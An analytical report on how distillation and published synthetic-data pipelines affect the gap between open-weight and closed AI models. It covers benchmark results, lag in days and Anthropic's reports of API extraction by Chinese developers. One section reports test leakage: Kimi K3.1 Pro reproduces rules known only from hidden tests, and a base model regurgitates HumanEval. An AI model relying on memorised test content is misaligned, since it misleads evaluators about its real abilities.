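At least three things had changed since 2023: the base models were better, the datasets were larger, and the examples contained the reasoning as well as the answer. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Gudibande and colleagues had expected better base models and larger datasets to help. Their finding about chat data still looks right, but "false promise" was too broad.

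### OpenThoughts 3 and held-out tests

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning data. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which produced better training data than DeepSeek's R1 despite scoring lower on benchmarks. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% over 12 tests, up from 24.0% before this training and 12.4 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

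The researchers had set four of those tests aside until they finished designing the pipeline. The student's score rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, from 2.0% to 42.7% on another mathematics competition, and from 16.3% to 51.7% on recent programming problems. But it fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many academic fields. None of the seven other trained models in the comparison scored above 12.7% either.

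Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing wrong answers from the training data, and none helped significantly. This suggests that student models learn a way of working through problems more than particular answers. It would also explain how Tencent's student could improve by training on solutions that nobody had checked.

Their results also show how much a claim that one model matches another depends on who tests them. DeepSeek reported a score of 49.1% on GPQA Diamond for its 7-billion-parameter student, but Guha and colleagues measured 33.2% for the same model. OpenThinker3-7B's 53.7% is 20.5 points above their figure but only 4.6 points above DeepSeek's. Scores also vary by chance, especially on AIME, which has 30 questions a year. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports repeated runs of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student in which its AIME 2024 score varied between 60% and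 80%.

### OpenThoughts-Agent: a pipeline for agents

In June 2026, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues extended the project to agents in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*. Earlier open datasets usually targeted a single test, but they wanted a model that did well on several. They ran more than 100 experiments on a six-stage pipeline, OpenThoughts-Agent. For each data experiment, they generated 10,000 trajectories and trained the small model Qwen3-8B on them.

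| Stage | What the team compared | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find tasks | 95 sources and ways of generating tasks | Artificial software bugs and people's questions about computers |
| 2. Mix the sources | Using only the best source, or the best 2, 4, 8 and so on | The best 4 |
| 3. Rewrite the tasks | Adding constraints or making them harder | No method reliably beat the original tasks |
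| 4. Filter the tasks | Selection by difficulty, by variety or at random | Tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest answers |
| 5. Choose a teacher | Five strong models | GLM-4.7, an open-weight model |
| 6. Filter the trajectories | Removing short ones, or ones that ran out of time | Keeping those with at least five turns |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five teachers on these tests, and its student was the weakest.

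The first stage made the most difference, and its effects varied between the team's two main tests, SWE-bench Verified for software repair and Terminal-Bench 2.0 for command-line work. A student model trained on SWE-Smith, a collection of artificial bugs, scored 32.3% on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. One trained on questions from SuperUser, a forum about using computers, scored 13.3% and 10.9%. The first student looks more than twice as capable as the second on software repair but clearly weaker on command-line work. The worst source produced scores of 0% and 0.4%.

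The team needed more tasks for the final dataset because collecting extra attempts at the same ones stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. Scores kept rising when they rewrote 997 forum questions about Tezos, a cryptocurrency, into more than 21,000 versions, although rewriting had shown no benefit at a smaller scale in step 3. They then trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories.

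| Test | Subject | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot* | Code editing | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL-Parity* | Use of software tools | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench* | Healthcare | 6.8 | 47.8 |
| GAIA-127* | General assistance | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal* | Finance | 9.3 | 44.0 |
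| **Average** | | **22.8** | **44.8** |

\* Set aside until the pipeline was finished.

The two largest gains came on tests the team had set aside, so the data did more than prepare the model for the tests used in development. Some of these gains probably come from learning the basics of acting as an agent. A model that scores 7% may know the subject fairly well but fail to use its tools properly. The small gain on Aider Polyglot is harder to explain, since most of the training tasks involved code or computers.

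The same comparison shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in ability. Another open-data model, trained on 18,000 examples, scored 51.0% on SWE-bench Verified, three points below the first model. On the finance test, it scored 15.3%, compared with the first model's 44.0%.

Raoof and colleagues released the data, pipeline and models. They trained only Qwen3 models, so they could not tell how much of the result depends on abilities Qwen3 already had.

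### Beside the frontier

On Terminal-Bench, the student remains far behind the best models. It scored 26.2% on version 2.0 of the test. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3实测* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, lists version 2.1 scores of 88.3% for the open-weight model Kimi K3, half a point more for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 84.6% for Claude Fable 5. Stronger models have appeared since. The change of version is unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points.

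The student comes closer on SWE-bench Verified. Training raised Qwen3-32B's score to 54%, closing about half of its gap with the open-weight model Inkling, which scored 77.6%. This is real progress, but the test no longer separates the best models well. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that testers have built several replacements because models now routinely do very well on it. In one of them, *SWE-Bench ProMax*, agents must restructure code across an average of 11.4 files, and the best model solved 41.2% of the tasks.

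Even scores on the same test can be hard to compare, because an agent's score can rise with a better harness, the program that passes it instructions and carries out its commands. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that, going by the results developers published in early September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be a better coding agent than GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. He doubts that ranking because developers disclose so little about their set-ups.

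### New and altered tests

Researchers can check for shallow scores by changing a familiar test or using a newer one.

| Model | Familiar test (%) | New or altered test (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 7 billion | AIME 2024: 51.3 | AIME 2025: 38.0 | 13.3 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | AIME 2024: 71.0 | AIME 2025: 56.7 | 14.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | AIME 2024: 69.0 | AIME 2025: 53.3 | 15.7 |
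| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | AIME 2024: 79.7 | AIME 2025: 69.0 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSWE: 75.8 | MaxxBench: 62.5 | 13.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSWE: 83.8 | MaxxBench: 68.0 | 15.8 |

The Skywork scores come from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1. The AIME scores may have dropped partly because the 2025 exam was harder. R1's score also fell, from 79.8% to 75% on one of that year's exam papers. Even so, the student models kept most of their scores on an exam that could not have been in their training data.

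MaxxBench takes 89 software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changes a detail of each, such as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports the score drops for the two open-weight models but includes no closed model, so its results don't show that open models are more fragile than closed ones. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of ability.

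There is also more direct evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro. Terminal-Bench grades agents with hidden tests. On nine of 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in those tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task doesn't mention any. An automatic judge counted these cases, and a few of the rules may have been good guesses. But an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 kept applying such a rule after they had edited the task to contradict it.

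Leaks can also reach a student through its base model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four open base models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in the original. Marking every leaked item as wrong cut its average over 20 tests from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of the four. That correction is too harsh, because the model could presumably have solved some of those items without the leak. DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points. If a university fine-tuned the Baidu model on clean data, the resulting student would still have test questions in its earlier training.

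Leaks do not always have such a large effect. The deliberately contaminated model in *Gaperon* still scored below 100%, probably because the rest of its data kept it from memorising everything.

### Which abilities transfer

Synthetic data most reliably transfers methods for solving problems with checkable answers. Small models kept their gains in mathematics and programming on new exams, and the benefits of training on tool use carried over to medical and financial tasks that the developers had set aside for testing.

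Broad knowledge transfers less well. DeepSeek's smallest student scored 36% as high as R1 on AIME 2024 but only about 19% as high on GPQA Diamond, after subtracting from both models' GPQA scores the 25% that guessing would earn. This evidence is indirect, because GPQA also tests reasoning and DeepSeek published no results for its students on simple factual recall. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and found something similar at an earlier stage of training. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse in many subjects. A mixture of one third reworded web pages and two thirds ordinary ones worked much better, and with large amounts of data it made training five to ten times faster. Synthetic data can help a model learn about the world, but the model seems to need real text as well.

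Reliability over long tasks may be the hardest ability to copy. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 97%. They score almost the same on single steps, but the first would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time and the second about 22%. *LoLBench* (2026) tests agents on large software projects, with instructions that average 5,000 words. Claude Opus 5 passed 53% of the tests for new features and Kimi K3 passed 33%. The relative gap was larger for whole tasks, with Opus completing 14 of the 100 and Kimi four. Kimi K3 had beaten two other Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in July.

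Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weaknesses can't be explained by small size. It was also far behind in one specialised field, hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% on British and American tests, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Open models seem to be getting more useful outside tests, though. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

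A student model's score can also understate the value of a dataset that makes later RL more effective. Lambert argues that distillation helps most when a model enters a new field, because it supplies the first examples of how to behave there, and that extensive RL then produces much of the improvement. Raoof and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B support this. RL alone raised the model's average on three agent tests from 2.7% to only 3.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories raised it to 15.1%, and RL after that raised it to 21.7%. A developer who judged the dataset by the 15.1% would have missed that fine-tuning on it also made the model able to learn from its own attempts during RL.

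## How much of the gap between open and closed models does published synthetic data close?

Nobody has directly measured how much of the gap published synthetic data closes. The evidence suggests that it does little to bring the best open-weight models closer to the best closed ones, but that it substantially improves the models that small teams train.

There are two gaps between open and closed models. The frontier gap is between the strongest open-weight model and the strongest closed one, and its size depends mostly on companies with thousands of chips and their own data pipelines. The small-team gap is between the strongest closed model and whatever a university group or start-up can train, usually by fine-tuning a smaller open-weight model. A published synthetic-data generator could shrink the small-team gap without changing the frontier gap if it gave universities something that open-weight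 developers like Moonshot already had.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers often express the frontier gap as a lag in days:

lag = t − T(s)

Here s is the open-weight model's score, T(s) is the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least s, and t is the day of the measurement.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175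 days before Amazon released Ergo's weights.

| Open-weight model | Year | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 175 |

These five figures show no steady trend. They also understate the lag a little, because it is measured on release day and then grows by a day every day until the next release. If the leading open developer published a model every 100 days, each 64 days behind, the lag would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114.

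Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 internally for two months before selling it, Kimi K3.1 Pro was really about four months behind at release.

Small differences in score can also change the lag by months, because closed models improve in jumps. Tencent's Persona Hub student model scored 64.9% on MATH in June 2024. The first OpenAI model in that comparison to score at least as high was the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so the lag was two to three months. The November 2023 version had scored 64.3%, so if the student had answered 30 fewer of the 5,000 questions correctly, its lag would have been more than seven months.

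### Whether the lag is shrinking

The answer depends on the test. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted in *Prediction* how far open models lagged behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the company's headline score. The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026. But when Dborin plotted all 18 scores that Artificial Analysis made available, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately.

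Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the same day that Dborin's line reached zero. He used a different index, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but open models had clearly not caught up. One reason to distrust the falling line is that the Intelligence Index changes its tests from one version to the next, which is why Raschka avoided it. Dborin's average also counts some subjects more than once, because four of the 18 scores are themselves combinations of tests.

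The size of the gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and Kimi K3 was much further behind on independent tests of hacking.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) because they think a single trend line misrepresents it. In each era, a closed developer took the lead by finding something new, and others then worked out how to copy it. The time open models needed to match the first closed model of an era fell by about half from each era to the next. Three eras give only two comparisons, which is weak evidence for a rule. The finding is also compatible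 with Dborin's flat average. If closed developers were improving faster too, open developers could match the first reasoning model sooner than they matched GPT-3.5 and still trail the newest closed model by five months.

### When a shared technique narrows a gap

A new technique narrows the gap between leading developers and followers only if it helps the followers more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) builds its analysis on this condition. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Suppose a leader has 10 units of computing power and a follower has 1. If a new method triples what each can do with a unit, they have the equivalent of 30 and 3, and the gap is still tenfold. If the method triples only the follower's efficiency, the gap narrows to 10 against 3. If it also raises the leader's efficiency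 by half, they have 15 and 3, a fivefold gap.

Epoch AI applies the condition to three ways of catching up. It doubts that followers can invent better methods faster than leaders, who have more computing power for experiments and pay higher salaries. Copying the leaders' methods helps more, but leaders also gain researchers and ideas from followers, especially when followers publish their work. Training on a leader's outputs looks most promising, because the leader has nobody ahead of it to learn from.

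Even that advantage is partial, since leaders can learn from their own unreleased models. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus for a period, and much of that lead came from good internal distillation from versions of Opus.

Epoch AI admits that its evidence on the size of the benefit is patchy. Training Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on the GPQA science test and by orders of magnitude on MATH. The difference between the two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability, and memorised questions may have inflated the MATH figure. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because Ai2 changed other things too.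 Overall, it guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage several-fold without removing it, but calls this guess weak.

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably gain little from a published generator, since they have their own. Moonshot and Alibaba are in much the same position. The large gains go to teams that had no good generator before, and those teams don't build the leading open-weight models.

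### Anthropic's account of the extraction

Most of the public evidence about distillation concerns private extraction, in which a developer queries a closed model through an API and keeps the results. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic concluded that these companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models.

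The later numbers are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. These totals cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
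| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Lawfare, an earlier letter from Anthropic to American lawmakers put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Either the campaign sped up over the summer or Anthropic later found more of it.

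In Interconnects, Lambert converted the February figures to tokens to judge how much the data could improve a model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's SFT dataset had 20 billion, and Lambert thought making it ten times larger would have been very reasonable, so he accepted that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter, but that judgement is out of date because DeepSeek made 80 times as many in two weeks of July.

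The conversion is less plausible for Alibaba. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times Olmo 3's dataset, and Alibaba is unlikely to have used all of that for SFT. Many exchanges may have been shorter, and Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of the number of training examples.

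If that last allegation is true, it also makes the lag harder to measure, because someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service, rather than by running the published weights, might occasionally have been testing Claude. Anthropic doesn't say that this affected any benchmark.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning

Even accurate counts of exchanges wouldn't show how much the Chinese models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Anthropic says its research found that fewer exchanges can produce significant gains, but its report gives no scores.

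Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important because it mainly supplies examples for SFT, which produces a smaller share of a model's improvement now that developers use so much RL. He adds that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 probably came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 to have been trained on its outputs. In his earlier reply to Anthropic, he wrote that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese models' abilities, and that its effect on the lag would be hard to measure.

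The researcher Beren Millidge, whose own company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' outputs, goes further and regards distilled data as a "cold start" for RL. RL can only reward successes, so a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from, and some examples from a stronger model help it start succeeding. The examples are convenient but not essential. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a pre-trained model using only RL, and it learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. A developer could also sample many answers from its own model and train on the correct ones. Millidge doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese developers much, because they could pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies pay people through firms such as Scale and Mercor.

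American officials take the opposite view. In an advisory reported by CyberScoop, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy. OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American allegations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique used around the world (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

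The analyst Ben Thompson agrees with part of the American companies' factual claim but opposes their remedy. He argued that developers now distil during RL and that this matters more and more, which prompted Lambert's reply. Thompson also contends that American open-weight models are worse than Chinese ones because American developers have to obey the leading companies' terms of service. He says these developers end up "distilling the distillation" by learning from Chinese models (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Raschka's figures fit this account, since the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, but they would fit equally well if Amazon had started later or spent less.

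The dispute is partly about what counts as distillation. Millidge is right that in RL a model learns from its own attempts, but the developer still has to supply problems and a way to grade those attempts. He says that the real bottlenecks are varied, cheat-resistant environments and reliable verifiers. Anthropic reports that the accused companies used Claude for this work, with Alibaba using it to help develop RL environments and Zhipu using it to write tasks and tests and to judge answers. Lambert doubts that using a strong model as a grader brings a large gain, and says that developers couldn't afford Fable for grading. His cost argument is weaker for tasks and tests, because a developer pays for them once and can reuse them throughout training.

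The effect of publishing a pipeline therefore depends on which components it includes. If Lambert and Millidge are right about RL, another million worked solutions would do little for a company like Moonshot, while a large public collection of well-tested environments might help more. Leading developers could use those environments too, so the frontier gap would narrow only if the leaders' own environments were already better.

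### Two partial tests of the companies' claim

*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower. ByteDance is not among the seven companies Anthropic accused in September. If its models had fallen steadily further behind those of the accused companies, that would support Anthropic. But ByteDance is also far richer than Moonshot and has data from its own apps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation.

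Kevin Xu makes a similar distinction in his newsletter Interconnected. After visiting most of the leading Chinese developers, he argued that independent companies distil because they lack good data, and that China has no mature industry to sell it to them. Developers inside large technology companies can use data from other parts of the business, so they need distillation less. He expected that an end to distillation would set some companies back temporarily. Anthropic's later figures don't fit this distinction well, because Alibaba, one of the technology giants he had in mind, has by far the largest total. Alibaba may have needed the data less than Moonshot did, but it apparently still wanted it.

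Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test. EconoTimes reports that, by the company's early estimates in October, they cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation from Claude is central to Chinese progress, models that begin post-training after the change should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November with a shorter lag than Kimi K3, but Moonshot could have collected the training data months earlier. Models released in 2027 will be more informative. Even then, a longer lag could also come from chip shortages, and a stable one could mean the companies had switched to other American models.

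### Who wrote the open datasets

A public dataset can only pass on abilities its teacher model had. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (2026) traced the teacher models behind 27 widely used open post-training datasets.

| Year of release | Main teachers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | American models wrote 82% of rows, mostly OpenAI's GPT family |
| 2024 | American and European models |
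| 2025 | Chinese models wrote 98% of rows, led by DeepSeek's and Alibaba's |

Much of the change is due to DeepSeek-R1, which became the usual teacher for open reasoning data soon after its release in January 2025. The percentages are rough, because a row can be a short instruction or a long chain of reasoning and one or two large datasets dominate each year. But the shift is clear, since nine of the 11 datasets from 2025 had Chinese teachers, and those teachers still account for 88% of rows when the largest dataset, NVIDIA's Nemotron, is excluded. In 2026, OpenThoughts-Agent also used a Chinese teacher, GLM-4.7.

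This matters for the gap between open and closed models because DeepSeek-R1 was an open-weight model. So were most of Alibaba's models, though Alibaba kept its best ones closed, as Epoch AI notes. When a GPT model generated most public synthetic data, the data could transfer abilities from closed models to open ones. Data from R1 mainly transfers abilities from one open-weight model to others. It can bring weaker models closer to R1, but it can't directly improve the best open-weight model, which is usually the teacher or a stronger model.

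Open models may still gain some abilities from closed models indirectly. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, public data generated by those models may be partly derived from Claude, as Thompson suggests. Lambert argues against the view that open models merely pass on abilities taken from closed ones. The strongest model is often not the best teacher for a given student, so developers may choose open teachers because they work well and are easy to modify.

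### What public data can do for a small team

How far behind a student trained on public data is depends on when its teacher came out. R1 was 130 days behind at release. A perfect copy made six months later would have been about 310 days behind on the same index. Public data can therefore keep a small team close to the frontier only if somebody keeps publishing strong new teachers, along with new data from them or a generator that can use them.

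The student's size also limits how much of the gap it can close. In Epoch AI's comparison of DeepSeek's R1 students, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.9 points lower than the 32-billion one on AIME and 3.0 points lower on GPQA. The 1.5-billion model scored 26.6 and 15.3 points lower than the 7-billion one. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it across a broad range of abilities.

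Within those limits, the gains are large. Training on OpenThoughts-Agent's data roughly doubled Qwen3-32B's average score, though the model stayed far behind the leaders on command-line work. DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model suggests that RL alone would have been a poor substitute at this scale. The argument that RL now produces most of the improvement applies to developers who can run a great deal of it and start from a very strong model.

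A small team that only wants to use a capable model can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it won't get a better model from any pipeline. Public data helps when the team needs a model it can afford to run, adapt or study in full.

### Isolating the effect of a published generator

We can infer little about public release from the record of private extraction. The companies that Anthropic accused already had prompts, filters and engineers, and they kept what they collected to themselves. Anthropic did not trace any of their success to a published generator in either of its reports. Those campaigns could have gone ahead much as they did if every academic pipeline had stayed private. A university can also run a published generator on an open-weight teacher without extracting anything from Claude.

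Studies of published pipelines usually compare the finished student with the model it started from, or with students trained on other datasets. To measure the effect of publication, researchers would instead have to compare teams that have the pipeline with similar teams that don't, and let both use everything else that is public. Suppose they randomly assigned teams to four groups, gave every team the same starting model, teacher, computing budget and deadline, and got the invented results below on tests that nobody had seen in advance.

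| What the team receives | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Tools and data that were already public | 40 |
| The same, plus a paper describing the generator | 42 |
| The same, plus the paper and the generated data | 45 |
| The same, plus the paper, the data and the generator's code | 46 |

The full release adds 6 points, 1 of which comes from the code. If closed models were gaining 3 points a month on these tests, 6 points would equal about two months of lag.

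The result would be more useful if every student went through the same RL afterwards, because RL could enlarge or erase the differences between groups. Some teams should also repeat the experiment a year later with a newer teacher, when the code might prove more valuable than the data. A group with a strong private pipeline should receive the release too, to test Epoch AI's condition. If that group gained 1 point, the release would have narrowed the distance between it and the other teams by 5 points. A well-funded academic laboratory could afford the work. The OpenThoughts-Agent team ran more than 100 experiments with a model of 8 billion parameters.

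Researchers can't randomly assign companies like Moonshot and Anthropic to groups, so they have to measure the effect on the frontier gap less directly. Ai2, which publishes its data, could train a large model twice, once with other people's published synthetic data and once with replacements that it generated itself for the same cost. The difference between the two models would show how much publication helped a capable developer. Researchers could also check whether the lag falls faster in subjects with good public generators than in subjects without them. Dborin found that the lag in coding fell by more than a year while the lag in most other subjects grew, which could be a sign that public generators help. But open developers also had strong reasons to catch up in coding first, with or without published data, because programs are easy to check automatically, which makes coding well suited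 to RL, and because AI companies earn much of their money from coding.

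## What a published pipeline saves its users

Readers can learn a pipeline's method from a good paper, so the pipeline itself mainly saves them programming and computing costs. SERA, a family of coding agents that Ai2 released in January 2026, is useful for estimating those savings because Ai2 published the generator, data and weights, along with detailed costs.

### How Soft Verified Generation works

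*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes Soft Verified Generation, a generator that turns any codebase (the source files of a software project) into training trajectories for a coding agent.

1. The program picks a function, a named piece of code that does one job, and one of 51 types of bug. It tells the teacher model that there is a bug of this type related to the function. Nobody has checked whether the bug exists, and often it doesn't.
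2. The teacher explores the code from that point and changes something. It may handle a forgotten case, tidy the code or correct the documentation. The changed lines form a patch, P₁.
3. The teacher turns this first attempt, or rollout, into a synthetic pull request, the kind of note in which programmers describe a change they propose.
4. The teacher starts again from the original code, sees only the pull request and tries to make the same change. This second rollout produces a new trajectory and a new patch, P₂.
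5. The program calculates how much of the first patch the second one contains:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

Here |P₁| is the number of changed lines in the first patch, and |P₂ ∩ P₁| is the number of those that also appear in the second. Suppose the first patch changes four lines so that a program for averaging numbers can handle an empty list. The second patch contains three of those lines and two others, so r is 3/4, or 0.75. The two extra lines don't lower the score. A pipeline with a minimum score of 0.5 would keep this trajectory, but one that requires a full match would discard it. Even a full match doesn't prove that the code works, because both patches could contain the same mistake.

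Verifying the trajectories made very little difference. Shen and colleagues trained models on trajectories that had passed verification thresholds from 0 to 1, and the models scored about the same with up to 7,400 examples. They trained their main models on unverified trajectories. They argue that even a wrong patch shows a student model how to read an instruction, navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, but warn that correct code may become necessary once a model has mastered these skills. They did only three training runs per condition, so they could have missed a small difference.

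Dettmers (2026), one of SERA's developers, says the team came across the imaginary bugs by accident. When they gave the teacher vague hints about real bugs, it often made unrelated improvements, and the students learned from these just as well. So the team stopped inserting bugs. A codebase with 1,000 functions can now yield up to 51,000 different tasks.

### Why leaving out unit tests saves so much work

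SWE-smith, an earlier generator of coding tasks, depends on unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as intended. It starts from a project whose tests pass, inserts a bug, confirms that a test now fails, has the teacher model repair the code and confirms that the tests pass again.

Every project needs a working installation with the right versions of all the software it relies on. *MEnvAgent* (2026), which describes a system for building these installations, reports that an ordinary local machine can build only 10 to 15 at a time and that an old project can take several hours. RL takes more work because the installations have to run during training and return results for each of the model's attempts.

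Ai2's team had 32 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, and for part of the work it was basically one person. Dettmers writes that the team first tried to verify its data with tests but gave up because it couldn't support the infrastructure. Soft Verified Generation still runs the teacher model in an isolated copy of each software project, but the project doesn't need to have any tests.

The team took its 121 codebases from the 128 that SWE-smith's developers had already published, which saved it the work of finding and selecting projects.

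### What SERA achieved and what it cost

The best model, SERA-32B, is Qwen3-32B trained on about 25,000 trajectories from the open-weight teacher GLM-4.6. It solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context window, up from 24.4% before training, and 54.2% with a 64,000-token window. Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight coding model of similar size, scored 50.0% and 59.1%, so SERA matched it only with the shorter window.

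Shen and colleagues compare the cost of reaching several earlier models' scores, assuming that an H100 GPU costs $2 an hour.

| Score to match | SERA | Earlier method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, 32.6% | $60 | $3,395 | 57 |
| SkyRL-Agent (RL), 39.4% | $352 | $9,202 | 26 |
| DeepSWE (RL), 42.2% | $1,920 | $18,360 | 9.6 |
| Devstral-Small-2, 50.0% | $9,000 | not reported | |

About $2,000 was therefore enough to pass earlier models with open data and code. Specialising a model to one codebase cost about $1,300.

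The $9,000 is the least certain of these figures. Appendices to the same paper put the cost of matching Devstral at anything from $6,000 to $47,000, depending on the teacher and on who runs it. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* reported $12,000 at launch. Most of these estimates come from extending a fitted curve:

y = c − a·x⁻ᵇ

Here y is the score, x is the cost in thousands of dollars, c is the score's ceiling (about 70%), and a and b determine how quickly the score approaches it. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a small change in its shape changes the predicted cost by thousands of dollars. SERA-32B itself provides a better estimate. At the paper's price of 17 cents per GLM-4.6 trajectory, including training, its 25,224 trajectories cost about $4,300. The model scored 49.5%, and the difference from Devstral's 50.0% is within the normal variation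 between runs.

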